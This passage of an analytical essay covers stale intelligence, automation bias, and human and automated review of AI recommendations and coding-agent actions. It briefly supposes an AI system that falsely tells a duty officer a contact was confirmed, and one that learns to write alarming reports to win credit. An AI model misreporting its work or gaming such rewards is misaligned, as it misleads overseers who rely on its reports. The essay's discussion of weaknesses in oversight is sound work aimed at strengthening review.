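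The Joint Chiefs were right that an agency can't do this for every fact behind every action. The weakness of their rule is that it depends on a commander becoming suspicious. Software can use other triggers, such as the age of an entry, the number of people the action could hurt, or whether the action can be undone. A ten-year-old entry for a building targeted with a cruise missile would meet all three.

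### Facts with expiry dates

Programmers call a related mistake a "time of check to time of use" error. A program checks that something is true, then acts a moment later as if it were still true. For example, it confirms that a file is safe to open, but someone swaps the file before the program opens it. The usual fix is to make the check part of the action, so that nothing can change in between. A missile planner can't quite do that, but can shorten the time between the check and the action.

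How long a check stays valid depends on the fact. The position of a building hardly changes. Its use may change over a few years, as at Minab, and an embassy can move in a day. Whether children are in a courtyard can change within seconds. An approval usually rests on several facts like these, so a single expiry date for the whole approval is either too late for some of them or needlessly early for others.

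An AI system can store each fact with the time when someone last observed it and the time after which it needs a fresh look. For the evacuation, the record might look like this:

| Fact | Last observed | Good for |
|---|---|---|
| The families live at the embassy compound | Last month | A month |
| The colonel has cancelled leave | Monday, by the clerk | Two days |
| No notice of an exercise has arrived | Monday, by the attaché | One day |
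| The airport is open | Thursday, 6 a.m. | Two hours |

The date has to be the date of the observation, but databases often record when someone last edited an entry. If a clerk at the DIA had corrected the spelling of "Minab" in 2025, the entry might have looked a year old when the knowledge in it was over ten years old. Similarly, an AI system that summarizes the old entry creates a document with today's date but no new information.

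A recheck needs new evidence for the same reason. Rereading the database, or asking a second model that reads it, would have repeated the error that the school was a naval building. The checks that could have worked at Minab were easy and used sources outside the target file. A planner could have looked at a recent satellite image or searched public maps and the web for the address. A program could also have searched the other tools in the building for notes about the same coordinates and found the 2019 note.

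Machines are well suited to this kind of work. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Although AI was suspected of a role in the strike, verifying intelligence is a different job from targeting. A system that searches for schools near every target can save lives even if it misses some, as long as no one treats its failure to find a school as proof that there isn't one. It should also use sources that the targeting system doesn't.

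Rechecking has a cost, and sometimes waiting is dangerous. Let *q* be the chance that a fresh look would find that a vital fact has changed, *H* the harm of acting on the old fact, and *D* the cost of the delay. The recheck is worth making if

*q* × *H* > *D*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that something has happened since Monday that would make the minister cancel the evacuation, and that a needless evacuation would cost £400,000. A recheck is then worth at most 5% of that, or £20,000. A phone call to the attaché costs almost nothing, so it is well worth making, even though no check catches every change and the true value is a little lower.

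In Kabul, the strike team believed that waiting might let a bomb reach a crowded airport, so *D* looked very large. At Minab, the target was a building, which couldn't move. Planners who wanted to hit the base on the first morning could have struck the rest of it and left the one doubtful building for the afternoon. Even rechecking the first day's entire list looks feasible. If all of the roughly 1,000 targets had been fixed sites, and checking a recent image of each took ten minutes, the work would have taken about 167 hours, or one long shift for 20 people. The United States could have done this in the weeks before the war, though tired people checking image after image would have missed some errors.

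The CNN report about ignored warnings suggests that an alert is not enough if anyone can dismiss it. If an action can't be undone, an expired fact should block it until someone supplies a newer observation, or until a named person with enough authority overrides the block and writes down why. Commanders will sometimes have good reasons to override the block, but they will probably do it less casually if their names are attached.

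A system also needs a rule for when it can't take a fresh look, because the attaché isn't answering or cloud covers the site. A good default is whichever step does the least harm if the old information turns out to be wrong, even when someone has already approved going ahead. If the agent can't reach the attaché on Thursday morning, it can move the families to the hotel near the airport and keep the aircraft on the ground.

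## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

A rule that a named officer must approve any exception works only if the officer checks each request. In the coup case, suppose the AI system has sent the duty officer forty requests this month, all of them sensible. The forty-first includes a false claim that the attaché confirmed the cancelled leave, though the attaché never answered the phone. The officer could open the call log with one click, but it's late, the last forty requests were fine, and there is other work to do, so the officer may approve the request without checking.

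Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking once the machine has given an answer. Acting on a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission, and approving the forty-first request would be one. Missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it is an error of omission. The officer would make this kind of error by sending the families to a closed airport because the system hadn't reported the closure.

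### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

The simplest reason reviewers miss mistakes is that people search less once they have an answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot on their minds, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that they defer more when checking is harder. The problem gets worse when a machine has been reliable, because people then watch it less closely, which psychologists call complacency. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

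Rare errors are also hard to spot when no machine is giving advice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets.

Reviewers may also accept an AI's wrong suggestion when they can see the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from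 82.3% to 45.5%. They all had the images in front of them, so requiring reviewers to see the evidence wouldn't have been enough to prevent these errors.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need, though this is harder to show because most experiments last only about an hour. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a model as an answer engine may form fewer hypotheses of their own, but much of the evidence comes from opinion pieces and surveys. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) followed financial analysts before and after the data platform FactSet added AI. Reports that drew on FactSet came out faster, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to those in other reports. Either haste or fading skill could explain the drop in relative accuracy.

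Distrusting a system can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it. Researchers call this kind of distrust algorithm aversion. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation will block the correct ones along with the wrong ones.

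### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in an unusually large experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, practised five times, and then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After each answer, most received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

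People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That's plausible, but the figures include switches after both right and wrong advice, so the low rate among the most knowledgeable could partly reflect stubbornness.

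Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and distinguished switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, looking only at the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Across all these disagreements, including those in which the AI was right, the public followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

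Both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. Rejections of correct advice made up about 45% of the disagreements in each group. Some of the people who rejected it may have felt sure of their first answer.

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training against automation bias could work. It might, but the experiment doesn't show that training made the difference, because the cadets were also better at the practice rounds. They got 77% right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would achieve. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because people could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

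There is more direct evidence for training in a narrower skill, telling real images from AI-generated ones. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* summarises an experiment in which 32 intelligence analysts had 30 minutes of this training. Their accuracy rose from 72% to 81%, mostly because they mistook fewer real images for AI-generated ones. It is unclear whether the improvement lasts.

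### When specialists review AI output

There is little evidence on intelligence analysts who review AI-written assessments. None of the 74 studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed measured whether AI support made decisions more accurate. The best comparisons come from related jobs.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible scams. He gave each of 167 security analysts a queue of 25 emails to judge, and some analysts also saw the agent's verdict and its reasons. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue, a harmless email marked malicious and a malicious one marked safe.

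| | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a wrong "malicious" verdict | 54% | 48% |
| Missed a wrong "safe" verdict | 46% | 17% |
| Agreed with a correct "safe" verdict | 86% | 65% |

(The analysts without the agent never saw its verdicts, so their column shows how often they reached the same answer themselves.)

Analysts with the agent still checked its alarms. They spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than analysts without it, and were about as good at spotting false alarms. But they relaxed when the agent marked an email safe. This was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that "safe" verdicts were right 95% of the time. Of the 20 emails marked safe in each queue, analysts with the agent would judge about 17 correctly, and analysts without it about 13. The agent alone would get 19 right but miss the one scam.

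Microsoft's product therefore closes "safe" cases without showing them to anyone, and Bono thinks the results support this. That probably makes sense for ordinary email. But the analysts caught more than half of the wrong "safe" verdicts, so for warnings of events like a coup, where one miss could be disastrous, it may be worth paying people to review the cases marked safe.

Doctors also did better with help. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin diseases, then showed them a model's answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

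Physicians were more likely to change their answers when they thought a citation supported the model. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought no citation supported the model kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept their answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read the citation more generously. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who expects citations to protect readers from a model's errors.

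Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to intelligence work, reported in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*. They gave 29 German soldiers 50 news articles about a poison gas attack in Syria and half an hour to brief a commander. The soldiers who had AI search and summaries, about half of the group, scored 18.2 on average, compared with 11.5 for the others. The gain came on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. On questions that called for an argument, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The researchers tested AI as an assistant and planted no errors, so their result is weak evidence of whether the soldiers would have caught any.

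Reviewers don't always defer to AI in daily work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This may be because the physicians had the patient in front of them.

The specialists did best when they could check a claim against something other than the machine's account, and when the machine helped them decide where to spend their time. Most of the speedup Bono measured came from sorting the queue. In the coup case, a system that puts the doubtful cables first may therefore help the analyst more than one that writes a persuasive paragraph about each.

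### Clicking "approve"

Software developers have supplied the most evidence on how people supervise AI agents, because coding agents ask them for permission many times a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person supervising an agent has to do their own work while judging whether each step is safe and predicting its effects. After enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem developers call approval fatigue.

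Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused that command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

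An automated check, which uses a separate model to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to the automated check would have raised the share of blocked commands by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. But even if real developers caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

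In response, Anthropic introduced the automated check, called auto mode, as an option in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans from August. The agent now carries out actions that pass the check and usually tries another approach when an action fails it. After three blocked actions in a row, it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

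Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, did much the same. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the company's checking model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats now involve an interruption. These figures show that users get fewer requests, but not how many dangerous actions get through.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval and was no longer reviewing the agent's actions. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Even a careful reviewer can't tell from "python3 setup.py" what is inside the script.

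Clearer approval requests seem to help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's instructions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Each approval request described the action in plain words, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

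That is far better than 13.6%, though the tests aren't really comparable. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, and some of the extra actions were harmless. For instance, most people were happy for the assistant to ring the airport.

Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less. They mostly chose "ask me", which only postpones the decision until the person is busy, and they approved two thirds of the extra actions the assistant asked about. Perhaps having rules made them feel safer, although Yan didn't test that.

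People also behave differently when they review a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, but users also know what they want done, so they can judge whether a plan fits. The duty officer can likewise judge "evacuate the families on Thursday" more easily than a request to run a query on the airline's booking system.

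### A thousand recommendations a day

Even careful reviewers have limited time. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 20 people review them, working ten hours each. If nobody takes a break, they can spend an average of 12 minutes on each recommendation. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch 70% of those, they miss six of the 20 errors each day.

The inputs are illustrative. The table changes one at a time.

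| Change | Errors that pass each day |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| The system is wrong 1% of the time | 3 |
| Reviewers catch 85% of errors | 3 |
| Reviewers catch 54%, like Bono's analysts with wrong "safe" verdicts | about 9 |
| Reviewers catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | about 17 |
| 40 reviewers, who catch the same share | 6 |
| 2,000 recommendations, with the same share caught | 12 |

The share of errors that reviewers catch matters most because it varies so much between experiments and depends on the other inputs. Doubling the number of reviewers helps only if they use the extra time to catch more errors. Doubling the number of recommendations cuts the time for each to six minutes, and if reviewers then catch only half of the errors, 20 get through instead of 12.

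Making an AI system more accurate may reduce the errors that get past human reviewers by less than expected. For example, if each reviewer sees 50 recommendations a day, of which one is wrong on average, and catches 70% of the errors, six errors get through per 1,000 recommendations. If the system's error rate then falls from 2% to 1%, each reviewer will see an error only every other day on average. If reviewers become less careful as a result and catch only 40% of errors, six per 1,000 recommendations will still get through.

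Reviewers also reject good recommendations. If they reject 5% of the 980 good ones, that makes 49 mistaken rejections alongside the 14 bad recommendations they reject. More than three quarters of their objections are then mistaken, and a manager who notices this may press them to object less.

### Target options within seconds

In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (June 2026) reported on a Pentagon tool that uses AI agents to speed up the choice of targets. He noted continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and how people will govern them.

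Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, about 20 people in one US Army corps used the Maven system to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

A commander who receives an option in seconds can take longer to approve it, and the staff could use the time they save to check it. That would improve safety, but commanders may ask for more options instead. If the tool produced one every ten seconds for ten hours, the 20 reviewers would have 3,600 options to check and a little over three minutes for each.

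A list of options also changes what the commander is judging. A commander who picks the best of three targets has compared them with one another, but may not have asked whether all three come from a database as out of date as the one behind the Minab strike. Kahn and colleagues are also concerned that standing procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If so, training individual officers to be sceptical wouldn't help much, because they would be following orders.

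### Remedies for inattentive review

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In the coup case, the duty officer would read the cable and write down a probability before opening the system's assessment. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians all answered first, and they still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the model was wrong.

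For important decisions, it is probably still worthwhile to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. The agency then has to give them the sources, since they can't judge without them. It also gets a record of every change of mind, so it can later count how often the machine's answer led reviewers to fix a mistake and how often it led them to make one. But reviewers have to repeat the analysis, which nobody can do properly for 1,000 recommendations a day.

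Another option is to have the machine explain its answers, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance. It also notes that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. An explanation of the coup warning will therefore help most if it points to something the officer can check quickly, such as the record of the attaché's call.

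Less evidence supports requiring reviewers to give reasons. People can type "looks fine" as easily as they can click a button, and if only those who object must give reasons, approval becomes the easier choice. It would be better to ask every reviewer for a detail they could know only by looking, such as when the attaché confirmed the leave. The officer with the forty-first request would open the log to find the time and see that nobody had answered.

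Managers can also plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, as Bono and Anthropic did in their experiments. Adding 30 false recommendations to the daily 1,000 would take about six hours of the reviewers' time. If they catch 21, the estimated catch rate is 70%, plus or minus about 16 percentage points. After 20 working days of this, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. Few agencies know their own reviewers' catch rate, and without it they can't tell how effective the review is.

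The planted errors have to look like real ones, so Bono attached to each scam an explanation that the agent had written for a similar but genuine email. Planted errors must also be harmless if someone approves them, so Anthropic changed only the text that the tester saw, not the command. Planting errors raises their share only from 2% to about 5%, and the people who labelled data missed more than half of their targets even when the share was 10%. Planted errors are therefore more useful for measuring attention than for restoring it.

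More reviewers per case can help, depending on how the agency combines their answers. Suppose each of three reviewers, working independently, misses 60% of errors. If a majority has to object, the group misses about 65%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. The labelling study found the same pattern. Pooling people's answers generally reduced mistakes, but not where individuals missed more than half. If a single objection is enough to stop an action, the three miss only about 22% of errors. But they will also stop about 14% of good recommendations if each reviewer wrongly rejects 5%. That rate may be acceptable for an air strike but too high for a booking system.

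Finally, reviewers can spend longer on fewer cases. If the 20 reviewers check a random 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, they have two hours for each. Even if they catch every error in the sample, they will find only about two of the 20 errors in the full set. Random sampling is therefore better for estimating how often the system is wrong, including in cases that looked safe, than for stopping mistakes.

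Human review works better when it covers unflagged cases as well as those an AI flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the checking of American food-assistance payments. When the AI detected fewer of the errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 reached it if people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

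The time reviewers have for each case also depends on how well a system identifies its own doubtful answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. With 1,000 recommendations a day, the 20 reviewers would have about 31 minutes per case with the first system and 41 with the second.

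## Learning from outcomes and from failures

Managers who plant errors in recommendations know which ones are wrong, so they can count how many their reviewers catch. Nobody knows at the time whether a real assessment is wrong, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. Suppose an analyst warns of a coup and the minister brings the embassy families home. If no coup follows, the analyst may have been wrong, or the colonel planning it may have backed out when he saw the embassy emptying.

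*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three ways intelligence services have tried to judge analysis: by whether a report met tradecraft standards, whether its judgments proved accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle, a former American counterintelligence analyst, finds weaknesses in all three but thinks each can still help an agency improve.

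### Grading a report before anyone knows the outcome

Each year ODNI's reviewers grade a random sample of reports against ICD 203, scoring each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). Two people grade a report separately and then agree on a result, which a third person checks. Instead of grading accuracy, they label judgments "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", which apparently describes how the analyst worded them and not whether they came true.

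The guidance for the scale isn't public, but van Gelder, whose research group had tested the scale, described its problems in a 2019 blog post. Graders working alone often disagreed about the same report, but combining the scores of three independent graders gave reasonably consistent results. This is mildly encouraging because ODNI also uses three people, though in a slightly different way.

Graders can agree and still measure the wrong thing. To judge whether an analyst has properly separated information from assumptions, a grader has to work out what the assumptions are, which is hard. A tired grader may just notice a paragraph about assumptions and award the points. Van Gelder calls this "box-ticking", and AI-written reports are especially likely to benefit from it. The grades have some value, since in another study they broadly matched the opinions of experts in van Gelder's own group,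 but nobody has an independent measure of quality to compare them with.

The standards also overlap. A report that ignores an obvious alternative probably argues badly too, so it can lose points twice for one fault. Adding up the grades would create another problem, though Van Gelder doesn't know whether ODNI does this. With eight standards graded from 0 to 3, a report with top marks for everything except logic, where it gets 0, would score 21 out of 24, while a decent report with 2 for everything would score 16. Multiplying the grades would give the illogical report 0, but it would also give 0 to a superb report that got 0 for visual information. Setting minimum grades works better, because a report then can't count as excellent unless its reasoning is excellent.

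Van Gelder suggests that graders could sometimes save effort by looking for specific faults instead of confirming every virtue. The official guidance is 26 pages long, too short to teach a novice how to judge an argument but longer than an expert needs. Looking for faults is probably the only realistic method for a duty officer who has ten minutes to check an AI-written page.

### Checking what happened

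In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for the government, reviewed 36 of its papers on communist intentions. It judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". The success rate was 69% of all 36 papers, or 89% if the eight are left out. Neither figure includes the committee's worst misses, the Berlin blockade and North Korea's invasion of the South, because it had failed to forecast them. The reviewers also admitted wording some judgments so equivocally that they left themselves a wide margin of error.

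In the 1950s, American officials tried to calculate a "batting average" for their estimates. Abbot Smith, who later ran the office that produced them, tried the calculation himself and reported that it "proved to be impossible". Some forecasts had no clear deadline, and for others nobody ever learned what a foreign government had decided.

A good accuracy record can also come from never warning anyone. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story, possibly too good to be true, about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year he told the people predicting war that they were wrong. "I was only wrong twice," he said, which is a success rate of about 96%.

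A single outcome is even weaker evidence of an assessment's quality. Suppose two analysts write about the colonel on the same day. The first describes how the clerk could know about the leave, considers the exercise and the border move, and puts the chance of a coup at 20%. The second writes that a coup is certain because the colonel has a cruel face. The coup happens, so the second analyst was right, but the same reasoning would have predicted a coup by any officer with a face like that. The first analyst wrote the better report, and her 20% may have been the correct probability.

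Outcomes become more useful as they accumulate. Suppose a careful analyst is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a careless one on 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a single question, there is a 40% chance that only the careful analyst is right, a 10% chance that only the careless one is, and a 50% chance that both are right or both are wrong. After ten questions, the careful analyst has more correct answers about 89% of the time. In medicine, too, it is hard to judge a decision from a single case. Azamfirei (2026), in *Decisions, outcomes, and learning from what didn’t go wrong*, points out that a patient's survival may owe more to luck or to a colleague's timely intervention than to the original decision.

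### Asking whether anyone used it

In October 1990 an American intelligence estimate predicted that Yugoslavia's federal system would break down within a year and that ethnic violence would follow. The estimate was well written and correct, but it had little effect on policy, and it's hard to blame the analysts for that. Officials were busy with the Soviet Union, and two of the most senior thought they already understood Yugoslavia. The estimate also concluded that the United States could do little to keep the country together, so even readers who believed it had no obvious reason to act.

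Usually nobody can tell whether an intelligence report mattered. Riehle once saw an operation that closely matched a report he had delivered a few days earlier, but he never learned whether the report had caused it. Readers rarely fill in feedback forms, and those who do tend to be very pleased or very angry.

Rewarding influence is also dangerous, because a false report can persuade a minister as easily as a true one. An AI system that earns credit whenever a minister acts on its reports may learn to write frightening ones.

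### Why failures keep happening

When a failure is bad enough, governments order an inquiry, which usually recommends reforms. Betts argued that such reforms can't prevent the next failure, because the evidence will still be ambiguous, analysts will still hedge, and the reforms will fade. He put most of the blame for major failures on leaders, who often dismiss correct warnings.

He also argued that the usual reforms create new problems or require too much of busy leaders. An essay on the website E-International Relations goes through his examples.

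| Reform | Cost |
|---|---|
| Assume the worst about every threat | Precautions are expensive, and constant alarms dull people's response to real ones |
| Give leaders several competing views | Leaders can pick the view that suits their policy |
| Appoint a devil's advocate | People discount objections that someone had to make |
| Merge agencies | Rivalry tends to return, and the merger creates new problems |
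| Teach leaders about their own biases | Few leaders have the time or interest |

Betts returned to the subject in a later book. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) quotes him as saying that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures", and adds that he favours small changes over radical ones. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of the book, explains that some demands conflict, since policymakers can't insist on both hearing many opinions and getting one agreed line.

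Betts is right that failure in general is inevitable, but this doesn't make any particular failure inevitable. Suppose a service makes 100 important judgments and has a 1% chance of getting each one badly wrong. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. If a reform halves the error rate, the chance falls to about 39%. The service will probably still have a disaster sooner or later, but the reform was well worth making. Azamfirei makes a similar point about medicine, where saying "nothing could have been done" can end the discussion before anyone has looked at which parts of the care could have gone better.

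### What an inquiry can prove

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote a post-mortem for the CIA on its failure to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran, doubted much of what the Iraq inquiries concluded. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) distinguishes two meanings of failure. An estimate can turn out to be wrong, or the work behind it can fall short of what one should expect from good analysts. Inquiries tend to treat the first as proof of the second. Jervis thought the Senate committee on Iraq did so almost throughout, calling an inference reasonable only if it had proved correct.

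Jervis proposed asking whether the committee would have written the same report if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons. Clearly it wouldn't have. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, a later article on Britain's Iraq inquiry, Jervis (2017) added that if the weapons had existed, few people would have noticed the overconfidence or the unexamined assumptions, because successes rarely attract scrutiny.

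Hindsight also makes remedies look better than they are. Colin Powell spent several days questioning intelligence officials about the material for his UN speech, and many mistakes still got through. Jervis was sure that if Powell hadn't done this, critics would have said that such questioning would have caught many of them. Every inquiry can also expect to find missed warnings. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, takes from Betts's work the idea that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure. The system also contains many false signals. After September 11, investigators seized on reports of Arab students at flying schools. Jervis was sure that if the attackers had used trucks full of chemicals, investigators would have found reports about truck-driving schools.

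His other objection is that inquiries study only failures. Suppose investigators look at 20 failed estimates and find that in 16 of them all the agencies agreed. They may well conclude that consensus is dangerous. But suppose someone then looks at 200 successful estimates:

| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies agreed | 16 | 160 |
| Some agency dissented | 4 | 40 |

In this invented case, 16 of the 176 estimates with full agreement failed, as did 4 of the 44 with a dissent, a rate of 9% for both groups. Consensus was therefore unrelated to failure, but nobody could have discovered that from the 20 failures alone. Jervis suspected that real successes involve just as much agreement, since people often agree because the evidence is good.

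Some faults don't depend on the outcome. No American had properly checked Curveball, and an officer objected to this in December 2002, before the invasion. The failure to check him would have been a fault even if Iraq had had mobile laboratories. An inquiry can guard against hindsight by keeping only the criticisms that a reviewer could have made before the outcome was known, using the papers then on file.

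Jervis would have accepted much of this. He thought the analysts made correctable errors, such as being too certain and failing to consider other explanations. But he concluded that correcting them would have made the estimate less certain without fundamentally changing its answer. Failing to check a source can therefore be a mistake without being the reason an estimate was wrong. To find out how much such mistakes matter, an agency would also have to count the unchecked sources in reports that turned out right.

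ODNI's random samples could help show which standards go with accuracy. The reviewers grade reports that later succeed as well as those that fail, often before anyone knows which are which, so someone could compare the grades with events years later. Riehle describes no such comparison. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* faults the agencies for neglecting this kind of sustained research and mostly adopting remedies that a few diligent analysts devised for problems they happened to meet.

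### Running the assessment again

An agency can check whether a model's answer depends on a particular piece of evidence by giving the model the same file with that item removed or changed. No inquiry could do this with the analysts of 2002, who could not rewrite the Iraq estimate as if they had never heard of Curveball. Allen and Peterson used the same method to test models' integrity, but they varied what the user hoped to hear rather than the evidence.

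Suppose the AI system in the coup case puts the chance of a coup at 60% with the clerk's cable in the file and 30% without it. The assessment evidently depends heavily on the cable, and this comparison is better evidence of that than the model's own explanation of its answer. But the comparison doesn't show that the clerk told the truth, or that his cable should have raised the estimate by 30 points.

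The answers also vary between runs on an identical file. If their standard deviation is 12 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17, so a ten-point drop after removing the cable could easily be chance. With 50 runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference between the averages is about 5 points, and a ten-point drop is very unlikely to be chance. Extra runs don't help with a mistake the model makes every time.

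Removing one document may also leave the model's estimate unchanged even when the estimate depends on what the document said. If the newspaper story that copied the clerk is still in the file, the model may reach 60% from the story instead. The tester has to remove everything that traces back to the clerk, which is only possible if the agency has recorded where each item came from. The tester also needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and saved copies of every web page, because an agent that searches the live web a month later is doing a different task.

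The worst problem with old cases is that the model's training data may include their outcomes. Almost any current model has been trained on reports that Iraq had no weapons stockpiles. If it receives the 2002 file without Curveball and rates the weapons as unlikely to exist, its answer may come from the evidence in the file or from those later reports. Changing the names may not stop it from recognising the case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a similar leak in a hospital tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of the tool's inputs in testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That information gave away the answer and wouldn't be available when the hospital needed a prediction.

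Testers can avoid this by using invented cases, or real ones that ended after the model's training cutoff, with searches limited to material from before the outcome. They can also ask the question without supplying any evidence. A model that still gives the right answer confidently has probably retained the case from training, though a vague answer doesn't prove that it hasn't.

### Keeping the judgments as they were made

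Rerunning an assessment shows what a model would do with a file, but an agency also needs to know what people concluded at the time. In The Cipher Brief in July 2026, practitioners proposed a searchable record in which analysts would store each judgment as data when they make it. In the coup case, analysts might make separate entries for the clerk's reliability, the weight of his report, and its connection to the colonel. Each entry would record the source, what the system did to bring it to the analyst's attention, and what the analyst then did with it.

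Nobody may revise an entry afterwards. Once the outcome is known, the agency can score the original judgment with a measure such as the Brier score and look for the weighting that caused any error. This would address two of Jervis's complaints, because the record preserves what people believed before the outcome and covers successes as well as failures.

The practitioners' claim that accuracy would become measurable "for the first time in history" is too strong, because the Canadian unit that Mandel and Barnes studied was already writing numbers beside its forecasts in 2005. Elsewhere the practitioners are more careful and concede that the record doesn't by itself make analysts more accurate. They also build the kind of system they describe.

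Tracing an error to one weighting will be hard. If a judgment rests on 30 weightings and turns out wrong, the outcome doesn't show which weighting was mistaken, or whether any was. It takes many cases with known outcomes to show, for example, that an analyst regularly trusts defectors too much.

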